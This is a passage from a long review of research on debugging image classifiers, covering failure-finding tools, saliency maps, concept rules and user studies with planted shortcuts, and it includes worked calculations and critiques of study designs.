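In a private survey, participants rated six statements about Barlow, and Singla and colleagues report overall enthusiasm. But nobody tried the same task without Barlow, so the study cannot establish how much the tool helped. The failures were also fairly easy to find. Thirteen participants started with a class that the model got wrong about a third of the time or more, and for tiger cats the error rate was 77%. Nobody carried out any of the proposed fixes.

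Another problem, judging by the online workers' answers, is that people can find a feature easy to describe and still disagree about what it is. One feature in pictures of scuba divers counted as easy, yet the workers described it as "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

### Describing failures in words

A written description of a model's failures is easier to discuss with a colleague than a set of photographs. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares several tools that produce such descriptions.

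| Tool | How it finds a failure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Groups images and errors, then finds the closest phrase | Labelled images |
| FD | Trains a simple classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones | Labelled images |
| B2T | Writes captions for images and extracts words linked to errors | Labelled images |
| DrML | Gives the classifier text instead of pictures | A classifier built on CLIP, and a list of attributes to test |
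| LaVMD | Also uses text, and a language model suggests the attributes | Unlabelled images |

Their own tool, LaVMD, works on classifiers that were not built on CLIP. It passes unlabelled images through both CLIP and the classifier, and trains a small network to convert CLIP's vector for each image into the classifier's vector for the same image. CLIP's text vectors resemble its image vectors, so the network can convert those too, after a correction for the average difference between text and images. The classifier's last layer can then classify a sentence as it would an image.

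To test the room classifier, LaVMD could try "a photo of a bedroom" and "a photo of a bedroom with a television" in 80 different wordings each. It would then calculate

error gap = error rate with the television − error rate without it

If the classifier gave the wrong room for 60 of the 80 sentences with a television and 4 of the 80 without, the gap would be 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. The team would have found the fault even though the intern's data contained no photographs of bedrooms with televisions. Methods that look for groups in the test images could not do this. The result depends on how well the small network imitates the classifier, so the team should confirm it with a few real photographs.

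Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested LaVMD on datasets with known weak groups, including blond men in CelebA. There it linked errors on blond hair to the words "man" and "beard", but also to "blue" and "grin", which might reflect new biases or just noise. On pictures of birds, some words made no sense and someone had to remove them by hand.

The researchers also used the words to retrieve images and counted how many of the top ten belonged to a known weak group. LaVMD's share was 95% for Waterbirds and 100% for CelebA, but 56% for NICO++, a dataset with more kinds of background. On NICO++, Domino scored 27% and a later method, FACTS, scored 62%. The comparison is rough because LaVMD was applied to a smaller network and the Domino and FACTS figures came from an earlier paper.

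These tests are also easier than a real search. On CelebA, the classifier's accuracy was 95.7% overall and 35.6% on the weakest group, and the researchers knew which group that was. A product team doesn't know whether its model has any weak groups, or how many.

### Do the tools help people find more?

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) compared the full version of a tool called AdaVision with a reduced one to find out what its main functions add. The 40 participants came from academia and industry, and all had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, vision or language processing. Each completed one round of testing with the full program, which suggested topics, labelled test results automatically and adapted its suggestions as they worked, and one round with those functions turned off.

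Participants tested models for classification, object detection and image captioning, and found coherent groups of errors even in models with very high accuracy on standard tests. Google's Cloud Vision service, for example, failed to detect stop signs partly covered by snow. Participants felt that testing was easier with the full program (p < 0.001). This probably affects whether they would use the tool again, though it doesn't measure how many serious failures they find.

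*Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (Song, Ramos and Bodik, 2023) compared two groups of ten employees at a large technology company. Everyone used Sprite, a program for building models from video, to look for errors in footage of a hospital construction site. One group could search only with a query language, while the other also had two charts, which showed predictions over time and compared two models' answers.

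The second chart helps people find errors before anyone has labelled the images. If one model outputs "no worker" and another outputs a box around a worker in the same frame, at least one is wrong. A person needs to look only at the frames where the models disagree.

The group with the charts found more images with errors and more kinds of error. It also had everything the other group had, so the result shows the value of adding charts to a search. Only 35% of participants had used machine learning for vision, and a researcher helped both groups with queries. Song and colleagues did not have participants retrain the models, so it is unclear whether the additional images would have improved them.

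| Tool | Who tried it | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 14 machine-learning practitioners | None | All could describe the images in at least one class |
| AdaVision | 40 people from academia and industry | The same program with suggestions turned off | Testing felt easier |
| Sprite | 20 employees, 35% with experience in vision | Query language only | More images and more kinds of error |
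| fAIlureNotes | 10 practitioners | The model's page on Hugging Face | Notes on how to handle failures |
| VibE | 6 vision engineers | Mainly interviews | One engineer traced errors to inconsistent labels |

These studies suggest that such tools can help people find errors once everything is set up, but in every case the researchers supplied the model and the images or the setting. A team that wants to use Barlow on its own product has to install it, run it on its own data, and find enough labelled images for each class. The studies did not measure that work, although it may determine whether anyone uses the tool.

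### Newer tools and AI agents

Recent tools leave more of the work to AI. Yuan and colleagues built VibE at Apple with CLIP and GPT-4, and DeepFix uses AI agents. Both tools suggest causes for a model's errors. If agents can run an analysis, engineers may not have to learn a new tool, and setup could take less work. Of the 2025 and 2026 tools covered here, VibE has the clearest test with working vision engineers.

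Automatic searches can also find far more failures than people can check. *FailureAtlas* (2025) looks for failures in image generators by trying simple combinations of objects and attributes before more complicated ones. It explored 439,467 combinations for one version of Stable Diffusion and reported 247,430 as failing. An engineer who spent a minute on each failing combination would need about two years of full-time work to check them all. The generator succeeded 57% of the time on one of them, a clock and a background in specified colours, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the product is for.

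*ProbeLLM* (2026), a similar tool for language models, searches for wrong answers and clusters them. It found more clusters in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86). *ProbeLLM* takes this as a sign that the number of clusters measures how varied a model's failures are, but a clustering program may produce more clusters simply because it has more errors to sort.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) tests whether its explanations of failures are right, a step most Delft participants left out. It studies AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. After finding a failure and proposing an explanation, it creates new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change everything else, then runs the same agent on them to see whether the mistake recurs. Across 22 agent versions and 10 benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and wrote 536 descriptions of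 the patterns behind them.

A vision team could test its suspicion about the stools in the same way, with photographs of different kitchens that all contain stools.

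## What do teams use explanations for?

Saliency maps were almost the only research tool that the Delft participants used. Participants had different ideas of what the maps were for, and some of those uses require information that the maps don't contain.

### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency map reuses a calculation from training. Instead of calculating how the loss would change with each weight, the program leaves the weights alone and calculates how the score of one class would change with each pixel:

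M_i(x) = ∂z_kitchen / ∂x_i

Here x is the photograph, x_i is the brightness of pixel i, and z_kitchen is the score for "kitchen" before conversion to a probability. If M is 0.5 at a pixel on the oven, making that pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The software ignores the sign of M and draws large values as bright spots. A colour photograph has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and a common choice is to keep the largest of the three results.

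A raw map of this kind often looks like scattered dots, because the gradient can change abruptly from one pixel to the next, or after a change to the photograph that nobody would notice. SmoothGrad, which researchers at Google published in 2017, reduces the speckle by averaging. The program makes n copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, and calculates a map for every copy:

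SmoothGrad_i(x) = (1/n) × [M_i(x + e_1) + M_i(x + e_2) + ... + M_i(x + e_n)]

Each e is a set of random numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

Suppose M is 0.9 at a pixel on the floor and 0.5 at one on the oven, so the floor is brighter in the raw map. In five noisy copies, the floor pixel gives 0.8, −0.7, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.02. The oven pixel gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.40, so the oven stays bright in the averaged map while the floor fades. Someone still has to choose n and σ. Specks remain if there is too little noise, but too much noise stops the model from recognising the room, and the map then shows the model's response to the noise.

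Other methods work on areas larger than a pixel. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each value summarises a patch of the photograph, so its maps show smooth blobs. LIME divides the photograph into regions, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's score from which regions are still visible. Because LIME hides regions, the bias that Jain and colleagues found with blacked-out squares can affect it too.

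### What a bright region means

In a gradient map, a bright region means that small changes there would affect the score more than equally small changes elsewhere. Each map applies only to one photograph, one class and one model.

Dark regions can still be important. Suppose the kitchen score rises with the visible area of the oven until a third of the oven is in view, and then levels off. In a photograph of the whole oven, a small change to any of the oven's pixels barely affects the score, so the oven is dark on the map. But covering the whole oven could change the answer to "dining room".

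A bright region in a heatmap also doesn't show what the model detects there. *CRAFT*, a paper on extracting visual concepts automatically, describes this as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees. If the heatmap highlights a kitchen table, the model may be responding to the wood grain, the straight edge or the shape of the legs. The team would need different photographs to correct each one.

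The map also can't show whether the feature is a good one, so somebody still has to judge whether a kitchen's table should matter. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* that a gradient at best describes the response to a tiny change, and that change might be impossible in reality. The gradient does not establish whether the model has learned the real causes behind the pattern in its data.

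### Four uses in the Delft interviews

The least experienced participants used saliency maps only to look for faults in the data. They looked at the bright patches in an image and considered whether the model was relying on something irrelevant or missing something it needed. More experienced participants did this too. For example, Participant 14 would plot heat maps for the kitchens and dining rooms that the model confused, to see what kind of situation caused the mistakes.

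This works best when the feature is obviously out of place, such as a cat. The television is harder to spot, because a map with a bright television in a living room looks sensible. Someone would have to notice that the sofa was dark in the same maps, or that the television was bright in every one.

Some experts used the maps to judge whether a model had overfitted. Participant 4 paid more attention to a map's general shape than to what it highlighted, and took tiny bright areas as a sign of overfitting. Balayn and colleagues report that experts had formed an idea over time of what a meaningful map looks like, but the researchers did not test whether the experts were right. The map for a bathroom photo might have a small bright area because the toilet is small in the picture. Training curves measure overfitting more directly, so a map's shape is better treated as a reason to check the curves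 than as a substitute for them.

Other participants kept the maps for a last check before release. Participant 15 would fix the model first, then the data, and only then look at the visual clues behind the model's decisions. Participant 9 considered this check very important where a model might be biased in ways that raise ethical concerns. But the check comes after the team has already chosen its model. Participants who did it also typically looked at a random selection of maps, which can easily miss an uncommon problem. If a model relies on a photographer's watermark in 2% of images, a random sample of 30 maps has only about a 45% chance of including at least one of those images (1 − 0.98^30).

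Finally, most participants used maps to explain a model's performance to other people. Participant 9 would measure success by accuracy and then use explanations to tell clients why the model worked. Participant 14 described meetings where the team showed specialists, such as doctors, that the model had learned the class. A map can be good evidence in such a meeting if the specialist can choose the images, because otherwise the specialist can't tell how many worse maps the team left out.

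Balayn and colleagues do not say how many participants described each use, and the example explanations they showed may have prompted some of the uses. Their summary is also a little unclear, because they write that non-experts described only the search for data faults but also that most participants used maps to communicate. Only 7 of the 18 participants were in the most experienced group, so both statements can be true of the whole sample only if many in the middle group count as experts.

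### Why some participants saw no need

A few participants would go without explanations if a model was accurate enough or did well on representative images. As the television example showed, both standards are only as reliable as the test images.

Participant 10 raised a more general objection, asking why we should insist on interpreting a model when we can't interpret our own brains. People do hire radiologists without inspecting their neurons, but an employer knows a good deal about how a radiologist trained and can ask why a scan looks suspicious. An engineer who inherits the intern's model has only the training images to go on.

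Some participants objected that nobody could define what the model should rely on. The objection is stronger for images of rooms than for images of moles or smiles, because a mole or a smile occupies a definite part of the image.

### What other companies did with explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations, in two groups. The first group was about 20 data scientists in technology and finance who did not use explanations. They hoped explanations would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, detect changes after release, satisfy auditors and answer customers' complaints. Their answers are weak evidence of demand, because Fiddler Labs, which sells explanation software, led these interviews and asked people whether explainability would help with the problems they had just described.

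The second group, about 30 people at some 20 organisations, is more informative because Bhatt and colleagues asked them how their organisations used explanations. About a third were executives, half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with responsible AI, so they probably took more interest in explanations than the average company.

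Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that the main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models. Before release, these engineers checked whether a model's reasons agreed with their own intuition or that of experts in the field. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. Customers and other people affected by the decisions received none. Only two examples involved images. No interviewee reported using global explanations in practice, though some were studying them.

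One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and that it sometimes became a formality. A last look at some random saliency maps could easily become a formality too.

Engineers at a company that analysed video of drivers used heat maps to see which videos produced false alarms and why. They expected their smile detector to rely on the mouth, but found that a second model, meant to detect raised cheeks, also relied on it. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth was a dependable cue in the training data. The maps showed what the models relied on, but the engineers had to judge whether that was acceptable, and they accepted it only in the smile detector.

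They could review the maps for one video in this way, but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps did not help, because a driver's mouth may be at the centre of one frame and near the edge of the next, so the average brightness of each pixel means very little. The company considered grouping similar maps automatically, but people would still have had to label the groups. For drowsiness, it instead used separate models to detect closed eyes, yawns and other signs, and a simple model to combine them, so engineers could see which signs led to the final answer.

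These interviews fit the Delft finding that practitioners use explanations to check their own models. Most Delft participants also showed maps to others, and the people they described were mainly clients and specialists. Few of these organisations gave explanations to end users, but that is a different audience, so the two findings may not conflict. Bhatt and colleagues also found that specialists often reviewed explanations, and that organisations treated their judgement as the standard for a good explanation.

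### Five engineers who use saliency maps

In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Sun, Gao and colleagues interviewed five engineers at length about saliency maps. The researchers recruited engineers who already used the maps, so the interviews cannot show how common the maps are. Three of the five used them only occasionally.

All of them used the maps to look for weaknesses that might affect a model on unfamiliar images. One, whose model distinguished more than 4,000 classes, also used them to understand why different architectures did better on different tasks. The Delft interviews do not list this kind of comparison as a separate use.

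The engineers found the work exhausting. One wanted to check a map for every image but looked only at some of those the model got wrong. The engineer with 4,000 classes could consider only a few major ones. A third, who worked on face detection, said judging a model from a few maps was often "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether the examples represented a real pattern or noise. This is a problem for diagnosis as well as for client meetings.

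Finding an unreasonable map did not necessarily help, either. One engineer who looked at a model's mistakes found "totally unreasonable" maps but still did not know what to change. Another had added data for a class on which the model failed, but the results were not promising. The engineers also had limited patience for improving features for their own sake. They would not sacrifice accuracy, and one said he would care less about better maps if accuracy did not improve.

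These interviews all appeared between 2020 and 2023, so they are poor evidence of how teams use explanations now that many build on vision-language models, which can produce an explanation in words on request. However, people still can't look at more maps in a day than they could then.

### Turning maps into rules

Some Delft participants wanted explanations that use words and cover many images at once. They could then ask whether a model had learned a feature known to cause trouble, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray, or get a quick overview of the training data. SECA, one of the methods the interviewers showed them, was designed for such questions. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *What do You Mean?*, partly because highlighted patches take a lot of manual effort to interpret.

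The process starts with a saliency map for each of many images. Online workers look at the bright areas and name what they contain, such as "bed" or "door". The software puts their answers into a table with one row per image and one column per concept. This invented example has six rows:

| Image | Sofa | Television | Bed | Door | Model's answer | True room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | living room | living room |
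| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | living room | living room |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | living room | living room |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | bedroom | bedroom |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes | bedroom | bedroom |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no | living room | bedroom |

The software then searches for *rules*, which are concepts or combinations of concepts that often accompany a particular answer. Rule mining commonly uses two measures:

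support = images with both the concept and the answer / all images

confidence = images with both the concept and the answer / images with the concept

The television is bright in four images, and the model answers "living room" for all four. The rule "television → living room" has a confidence of 4/4 = 1 and a support of 4/6 = 0.67. The rule "bed → bedroom" has a confidence of 2/3, because of image 6. If a team found these two rules in a few hundred images instead of six, it would have good reason to suspect that the model gives more weight to a television than to a bed.

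The slides for the Delft interviews included the rules "oven → kitchen" with a confidence of 0.9 and "door → bedroom" with 0.6. The second rule deserves attention because every kind of room has a door. A high confidence can also be meaningless. If a model answers "living room" for 90% of all images, nearly any concept will predict that answer with a confidence of about 0.9, so the team should compare a rule's confidence with how often the model gives that answer across all images.

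With a table, an engineer can count cases instead of inspecting maps by eye. To find out whether an X-ray model relies on pacemakers, the engineer selects the rows in which a pacemaker was bright on the map and compares the model's answers with those in the other rows. The engineers Sun and colleagues interviewed could have used this method to check whether a few odd maps formed a pattern.

However, the rules can only include what the maps highlight. If the oven is dark on the map because the score has levelled off, workers will not record it and no rule will include it. The rules are also correlations, so if sofas and televisions were nearly always bright together, the team would still have to cover each one in turn to find out which one the model relies on.

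Another difficulty is that workers may use different words for the same object. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026) examined how 20 people organised a collection of images into their own concepts. About 60% of the concepts came from only one person, and no concept appeared in everyone's scheme. SECA's workers may agree more, because naming a highlighted object leaves less freedom than exploring a collection. But if they label the same object "couch", "sofa" and "furniture", the software will count three separate concepts unless somebody merges them.

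CLIP could not simply have replaced the people in that study, because for half of them, its similarity scores agreed at least moderately with their own sorting on at most about a fifth of their concepts. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues write in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that defining concepts by hand still often limits explanations of this kind, and that many automatic methods produce noisy ones. *CRAFT* extracts concepts from the model automatically, but a person would still have to decide what each one represents and whether it belongs in the class.

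### Scoring the overlap between a map and an object

A team that knows which part of the picture should matter can score its maps without naming everything in them. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels. G contains the pixels of the object, which a person has marked, and S contains the pixels that a saliency method ranks as important. Three scores describe how they overlap:

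intersection over union = pixels in both G and S / pixels in G or S or both

object coverage = pixels in both G and S / pixels in G

saliency coverage = pixels in both G and S / pixels in S

Suppose the object has 100 pixels, the map has 50 salient pixels, and 40 of these lie on the object. The object and the salient pixels together cover 100 + 50 − 40 = 110 pixels, so intersection over union is 40/110 ≈ 0.36. Object coverage is 40/100 = 0.40, and saliency coverage is 40/50 = 0.80. The salient pixels are mostly on the object but cover less than half of it. This could happen if a dog classifier relied on the dog's face.

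Boggust and colleagues combined these scores with whether the answer was right, and distinguished eight patterns. Their examples come from ImageNet.

| Pattern | Answer | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High intersection over union | Nearly the whole truck matters |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High saliency coverage, low object coverage | A tractor's tyre is enough |
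| Sufficient context | Right | Low intersection over union | A helmet leads to "snowmobile" |
| Context dependent | Right | High object coverage, low saliency coverage | A streetcar and its tracks both matter |
| Confuser | Wrong | High intersection over union | A moped gets the answer "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low object coverage | Two dogs' faces in a shopping cart lead to "whippet" |
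| Distractor | Wrong | Low intersection over union | A church behind a moped leads to "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High object coverage, low saliency coverage | A field beside a truck leads to "harvester" |

The third row is the most useful for proactive search because it selects right answers that seem to rely on the background, which a confusion matrix counts as successes. The scores also avoid the driver-video company's problem with averages. Mouths move around the frame, so the average brightness of a pixel means little, but the company could average the share of salient pixels that fall on the mouth, wherever it is. This would require a mouth outline for every frame, perhaps from another model.

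Both coverage scores also depend on the brightness threshold chosen for counting a pixel as salient. In the example above, a lower threshold might give 120 salient pixels, of which 70 lie on the object. Object coverage would then rise from 0.40 to 0.70 and saliency coverage would fall from 0.80 to 0.58, for the same model and photograph. Boggust and colleagues report that their method works with several ways of setting the threshold, but a team should still choose one before comparing two models.

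The researchers spent 30 minutes with a dermatologist to see what a specialist would think of the scores for a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The dermatologist started to trust the model on seeing cases where it relied on the lesion. In the images with low overlap, the dermatologist then saw that the model had often relied on surrounding skin, or on objects that occurred only with benign lesions. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many such images there were.

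But the dermatologist did not treat every low score as a fault. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so the surrounding skin might contain a real sign of disease. A team can use the scores to choose which images to review, but the reviewer has to know the subject. Boggust and colleagues think a random selection might have missed the repeated reliance on the background. That seems likely, but they tried the tool with only one dermatologist and did not compare it with a random selection. Experiments with planted faults can test more directly whether explanations help people find them.

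### Correcting a model through its maps

Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse because the engineers complained that they could not act on what explanations showed them. An engineer marks where the model's explanation map should be bright, and DeepFuse uses those marks to train the model.

An object detector first names the things that fall within the bright areas of each map. The engineer says which kinds of object are relevant, and the tool sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones. The engineer can overrule it. For each unreasonable map, the tool suggests a better outline, which the engineer accepts or redraws. The tool then fine-tunes the model on two goals at once. In simplified form:

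total loss = prediction loss + λ × map loss

The map loss is high when the model's map differs from the marked area, and λ sets its weight. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term, which doesn't measure what features the model relies on. If somebody had marked the sofa, the second term would raise the loss of a model that recognised living rooms by their televisions.

The researchers tested DeepFuse on a classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female. They put a green star in the corner of a third of the male training images and none of the female ones. In the validation and test sets, they put the star on every female image and no male ones. The classifier, an 18-layer ResNet, correctly labelled 74% of images without stars. On the validation images with stars, it labelled 77.6% of the women as male.

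Twelve people with experience of such models, half from universities and half from industry, spent an average of about 25 minutes inspecting and correcting the maps. The fine-tuning took several hours, so they returned the next day to see the results on 500 test images.

| Model | Accuracy | Intersection over union of map and person | Share of maps rated reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
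| After ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| After fine-tuning with corrected maps (average of 12 models) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain in accuracy. The corrected maps added four percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 test images. Sun and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.00001), but their test seems to treat one ordinary model as if it were twelve. All twelve corrected models beat that one model, but if it happened to train poorly, they could have done so without much help from the maps. Repeating the ordinary fine-tuning twelve times, with the images in a different random order each time, would have given a fairer comparison.

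Another problem is that the researchers appear to have fine-tuned the models on the validation images, where only women had stars, just as in the test set. A model could have improved by learning the opposite shortcut, that a star means "female". The improved maps suggest that the corrected models relied more on the person, but they are not independent evidence, because the fine-tuning trained the models to produce such maps. A test set with stars on half of the men and half of the women would have shown whether the models still used the star.

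Participants liked the method, and most rated it better than their current practice, but six of the twelve noted that people may disagree about where a map should be bright. The tool also did little to reduce errors on images where the map was reasonable but the answer was wrong. The bright area in those images is already on the person, so moving it there can't help, and the error must come from how the model processes something within that area.

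The room classifier would make the disagreement worse. DeepFuse and *Shared Interest* both need somebody to mark the relevant pixels, but a kitchen fills the whole photograph. If the engineer marks everything, even a map that highlights a cat counts as reasonable. If the engineer marks only the oven and the hob, training will penalise a model for using the sink.

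## Do explanations help people find faults?

When experimenters plant a fault in a model, they know what it is and can count how many people find it. If they give explanations to only some of those people, they can also measure how much the explanations help. In a 2022 study from Delft, researchers planted faults in a working model but gave explanations to everyone, so there was no group without explanations to compare against.

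### A bird classifier with planted faults

In that study, Balayn and colleagues gave 18 practitioners an hour each with a classifier for ten bird species. Six participants had built a vision model at most once, five had less than four years' experience, and seven had more. The scenario was the same as for the room classifier, except that the company wanted an app for bird lovers and the intern's model existed, so participants could examine it.

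The researchers planted most of the faults through their choice of images.

| Fault | Training images | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature, wrong answers | Cacti in every picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no others | It missed Gila woodpeckers without a cactus |
| Irrelevant feature, right answers | Water in every picture of a hooded merganser and in no others | It did well because the test images had the same pattern |
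| Incomplete feature, wrong answers | Only the red male pine grosbeaks | It mistook yellow females for other species |
| Incomplete feature, right answers | Monk parakeets as the only green birds | It recognised them by their colour alone |
| Distribution shift | Pictures from the web | Users' photographs would differ |

Wrong answers in the confusion matrix could lead a participant to the cacti or the red grosbeaks, but not to the water or the green parakeets. Whether the cactus is a fault at all is also debatable. Gila woodpeckers often nest in cacti, so a cactus is real evidence for the species, though a model that needs one to identify the bird will fail when the bird is at a garden feeder.

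Participants could move between five tabs. When they clicked on a cell of the confusion matrix, they saw the misclassified images next to correctly classified ones of both species, all with SmoothGrad maps. Another tab listed rules from SECA, which turns the bright areas of many maps into words. If a cactus was bright in 20 of 100 images and the model got 5 of those 20 right, the tab showed that the model used the cactus 20% of the time and was correct in 25% of those cases. Participants could also search for images that contained a cactus, or read which features an expert would use to recognise each bird. The fifth tab put the main functions on one page.

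The researchers gave 1 point for identifying a fault and proposing a suitable remedy, and 0.5 for only describing the fault well. For example, someone who worked out that the model relied on cacti and proposed adding photos of Gila woodpeckers in other settings would get the full point.

### What the participants found

Participants scored 3.5 on average, and some experienced ones reached 7. Balayn and colleagues count two thirds of the participants as successful but do not say what score they required.

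After letting the participants explore, the researchers raised four specific failures with them. Some who were stuck succeeded after hearing how others had used the explanations. The published scores do not appear to separate what participants found alone from what they found after such hints.

Three of the seven most experienced participants found fewer than two faults, and the researchers left them out of the plots. None of the three wanted to look for faults in the model's features, and one cared only about unknown unknowns, which the software did not cover. That may explain their scores, but a team choosing a tool would want to know that some experts won't use it. If the average of 3.5 faults also excludes them, the average for all 18 participants would be between 2.9 and 3.2. Leaving them out also weakens the finding that people with vision experience found more faults than people without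 it.

The explanations seemed to lead to more precise remedies. Five participants wanted to add classes, for example by separating male and female pine grosbeaks. Three noticed that the images, or the birds in them, were too small to show the differences between some species. Balayn and colleagues consider these ideas more precise than those from their earlier interviews. They also saw more participants check a hypothesis before moving on to a correction.

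But the only comparison is with the earlier interviews, which were about an imaginary model. Participants with a working model, several hundred images and a search function might have checked more hypotheses even without saliency maps. The page of expert knowledge could also have helped by itself, since participants could read there that a bird's colours matter and its background doesn't.

Participants usually began with the model's wrong answers and forgot that it could still rely on a bad feature for a species it classified accurately. Some discovered the water by accident when they compared misclassified images with correctly classified ones. Others saw "water" or "branch" in the list of rules and recognised that a bird classifier shouldn't need it. A few examined the matrix cells for correct predictions, usually starting with the species that had the lowest accuracy.

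Rare failures remained difficult to diagnose. The model mistook one lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both experts, could suggest a plausible cause. The rest had no second example of the error to compare it with.

### How explanations misled people

Many participants assumed that the features a map highlighted in correctly classified images were good ones, so they blamed the different features highlighted in misclassified images. For example, if the map highlights a cactus in a correctly classified woodpecker image and the bird's wings in a misclassified one, this reasoning suggests that the wings are the problem. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about the assumption.

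The rules also misled some participants, who paid attention to rules that applied to very few images. Suppose "purple" is bright in only three images and the model gets all three wrong. The tab would show an error rate of 100%, but with so few images the true rate could be as low as 29%.

A rule can also look important only because of the two species someone is comparing. Yellow plumage separates American goldfinches from buffleheads, which are black-and-white ducks, but not from lesser goldfinches. Participants preferred comparisons of two species because each comparison matched a cell of the confusion matrix. Only one participant raised this problem.

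*Confirmation bias* is people's tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what they already believe. After looking at a few images, one participant decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species. This idea was partly right, so it was easy to confirm. The participant looked at other species, found the idea confirmed, and stopped without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults.

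The problem is that many images fit more than one explanation. How much a result should change someone's mind depends on this ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model uses colour / chance of the result if it uses shape)

Suppose a model would recognise a red male grosbeak 95% of the time whether it used colour or shape. Twenty such pictures would not change the odds that it uses colour rather than shape. But if a model that uses colour would mistake a goldfinch in reddish light for a grosbeak 60% of the time, and one that uses shape would do so 5% of the time, a single such mistake multiplies those odds by 12. The test set contained such a picture, and some participants understood the mistake by comparing the picture's saliency map with the rules for pine grosbeaks.

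The search tab could have helped participants look for exceptions, but only half used it. Only two asked how the saliency maps were made, and none considered that some bright pixels might be noise. Four questioned whether the rules described what the model used.

### Which faults can a saliency map reveal?

A person can also miss a fault because the explanation shows no sign of it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used computer tests to check for this problem in 15 explanation methods, including SmoothGrad and LIME. They planted faults in the training data, the model's weights and the images given to the model after training.

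For the first test, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained model classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animal were there, so it had learned the shortcut. They then compared each method's maps with an ideal map in which the background was bright and the animal dark. They used structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08, although they did well on an easier comparison with the map of the background alone. Overall, the maps showed that the background mattered.

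In the second test, the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A dog labelled "bird" still produces a map that highlights the dog, because the error is in the label and the map shows only locations in the image.

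In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back. The saliency maps from one family of methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed when only the later layers were random. Such a map can look sensible even when the model is broken. A team can run the same test on its own software, and it should distrust any method whose maps hardly change.

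The last test used small pictures of clothing. Maps from models that had never been trained on clothing often looked much like the map from the model that had, though the methods usually ranked the pixels in a completely different order. An engineer comparing the maps by eye could therefore miss that a model was receiving the wrong kind of image.

### Would people sell the faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and one of three kinds of map, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One kind of map, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients as the picture changes step by step from a blank image to the real one. The table shows the median ratings for three of the five models.

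| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model with random labels, but mostly because its answers were wrong. This model was also more extreme than the one in the computer test, with all its labels randomised instead of 10%. It would give the right breed only about one time in ten, so anyone who could recognise the breeds could reject it without looking at a map.

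The background model is a better test of the maps. Participants rated it two points lower than the healthy model with two of the three kinds of map, and most said the maps did not highlight what they expected. But some would still have recommended it, and those who saw Integrated Gradients gave both models the same median rating. Since nobody rated the models without maps, we can't tell from this study how much of the drop came from the maps.

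The researchers caution that people may have relied on the model's answers because they knew dog breeds. Someone who can't read an X-ray couldn't judge the model's answers this way, and might depend more on the explanation.

### What if nobody suspects the shortcut?

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who inherits a model for knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture, but the engineer doesn't know this. They planted three shortcuts in models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they used this measure:

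spurious score = images that switch to the linked class when the signal is added / images tested

The test starts with images that lack the signal and that the model places in another class. For the room classifier, the team could add a television to 100 pictures that the model doesn't call living rooms. If the model then called 90 of them living rooms, the score would be 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and healthy if it scored below 0.1.

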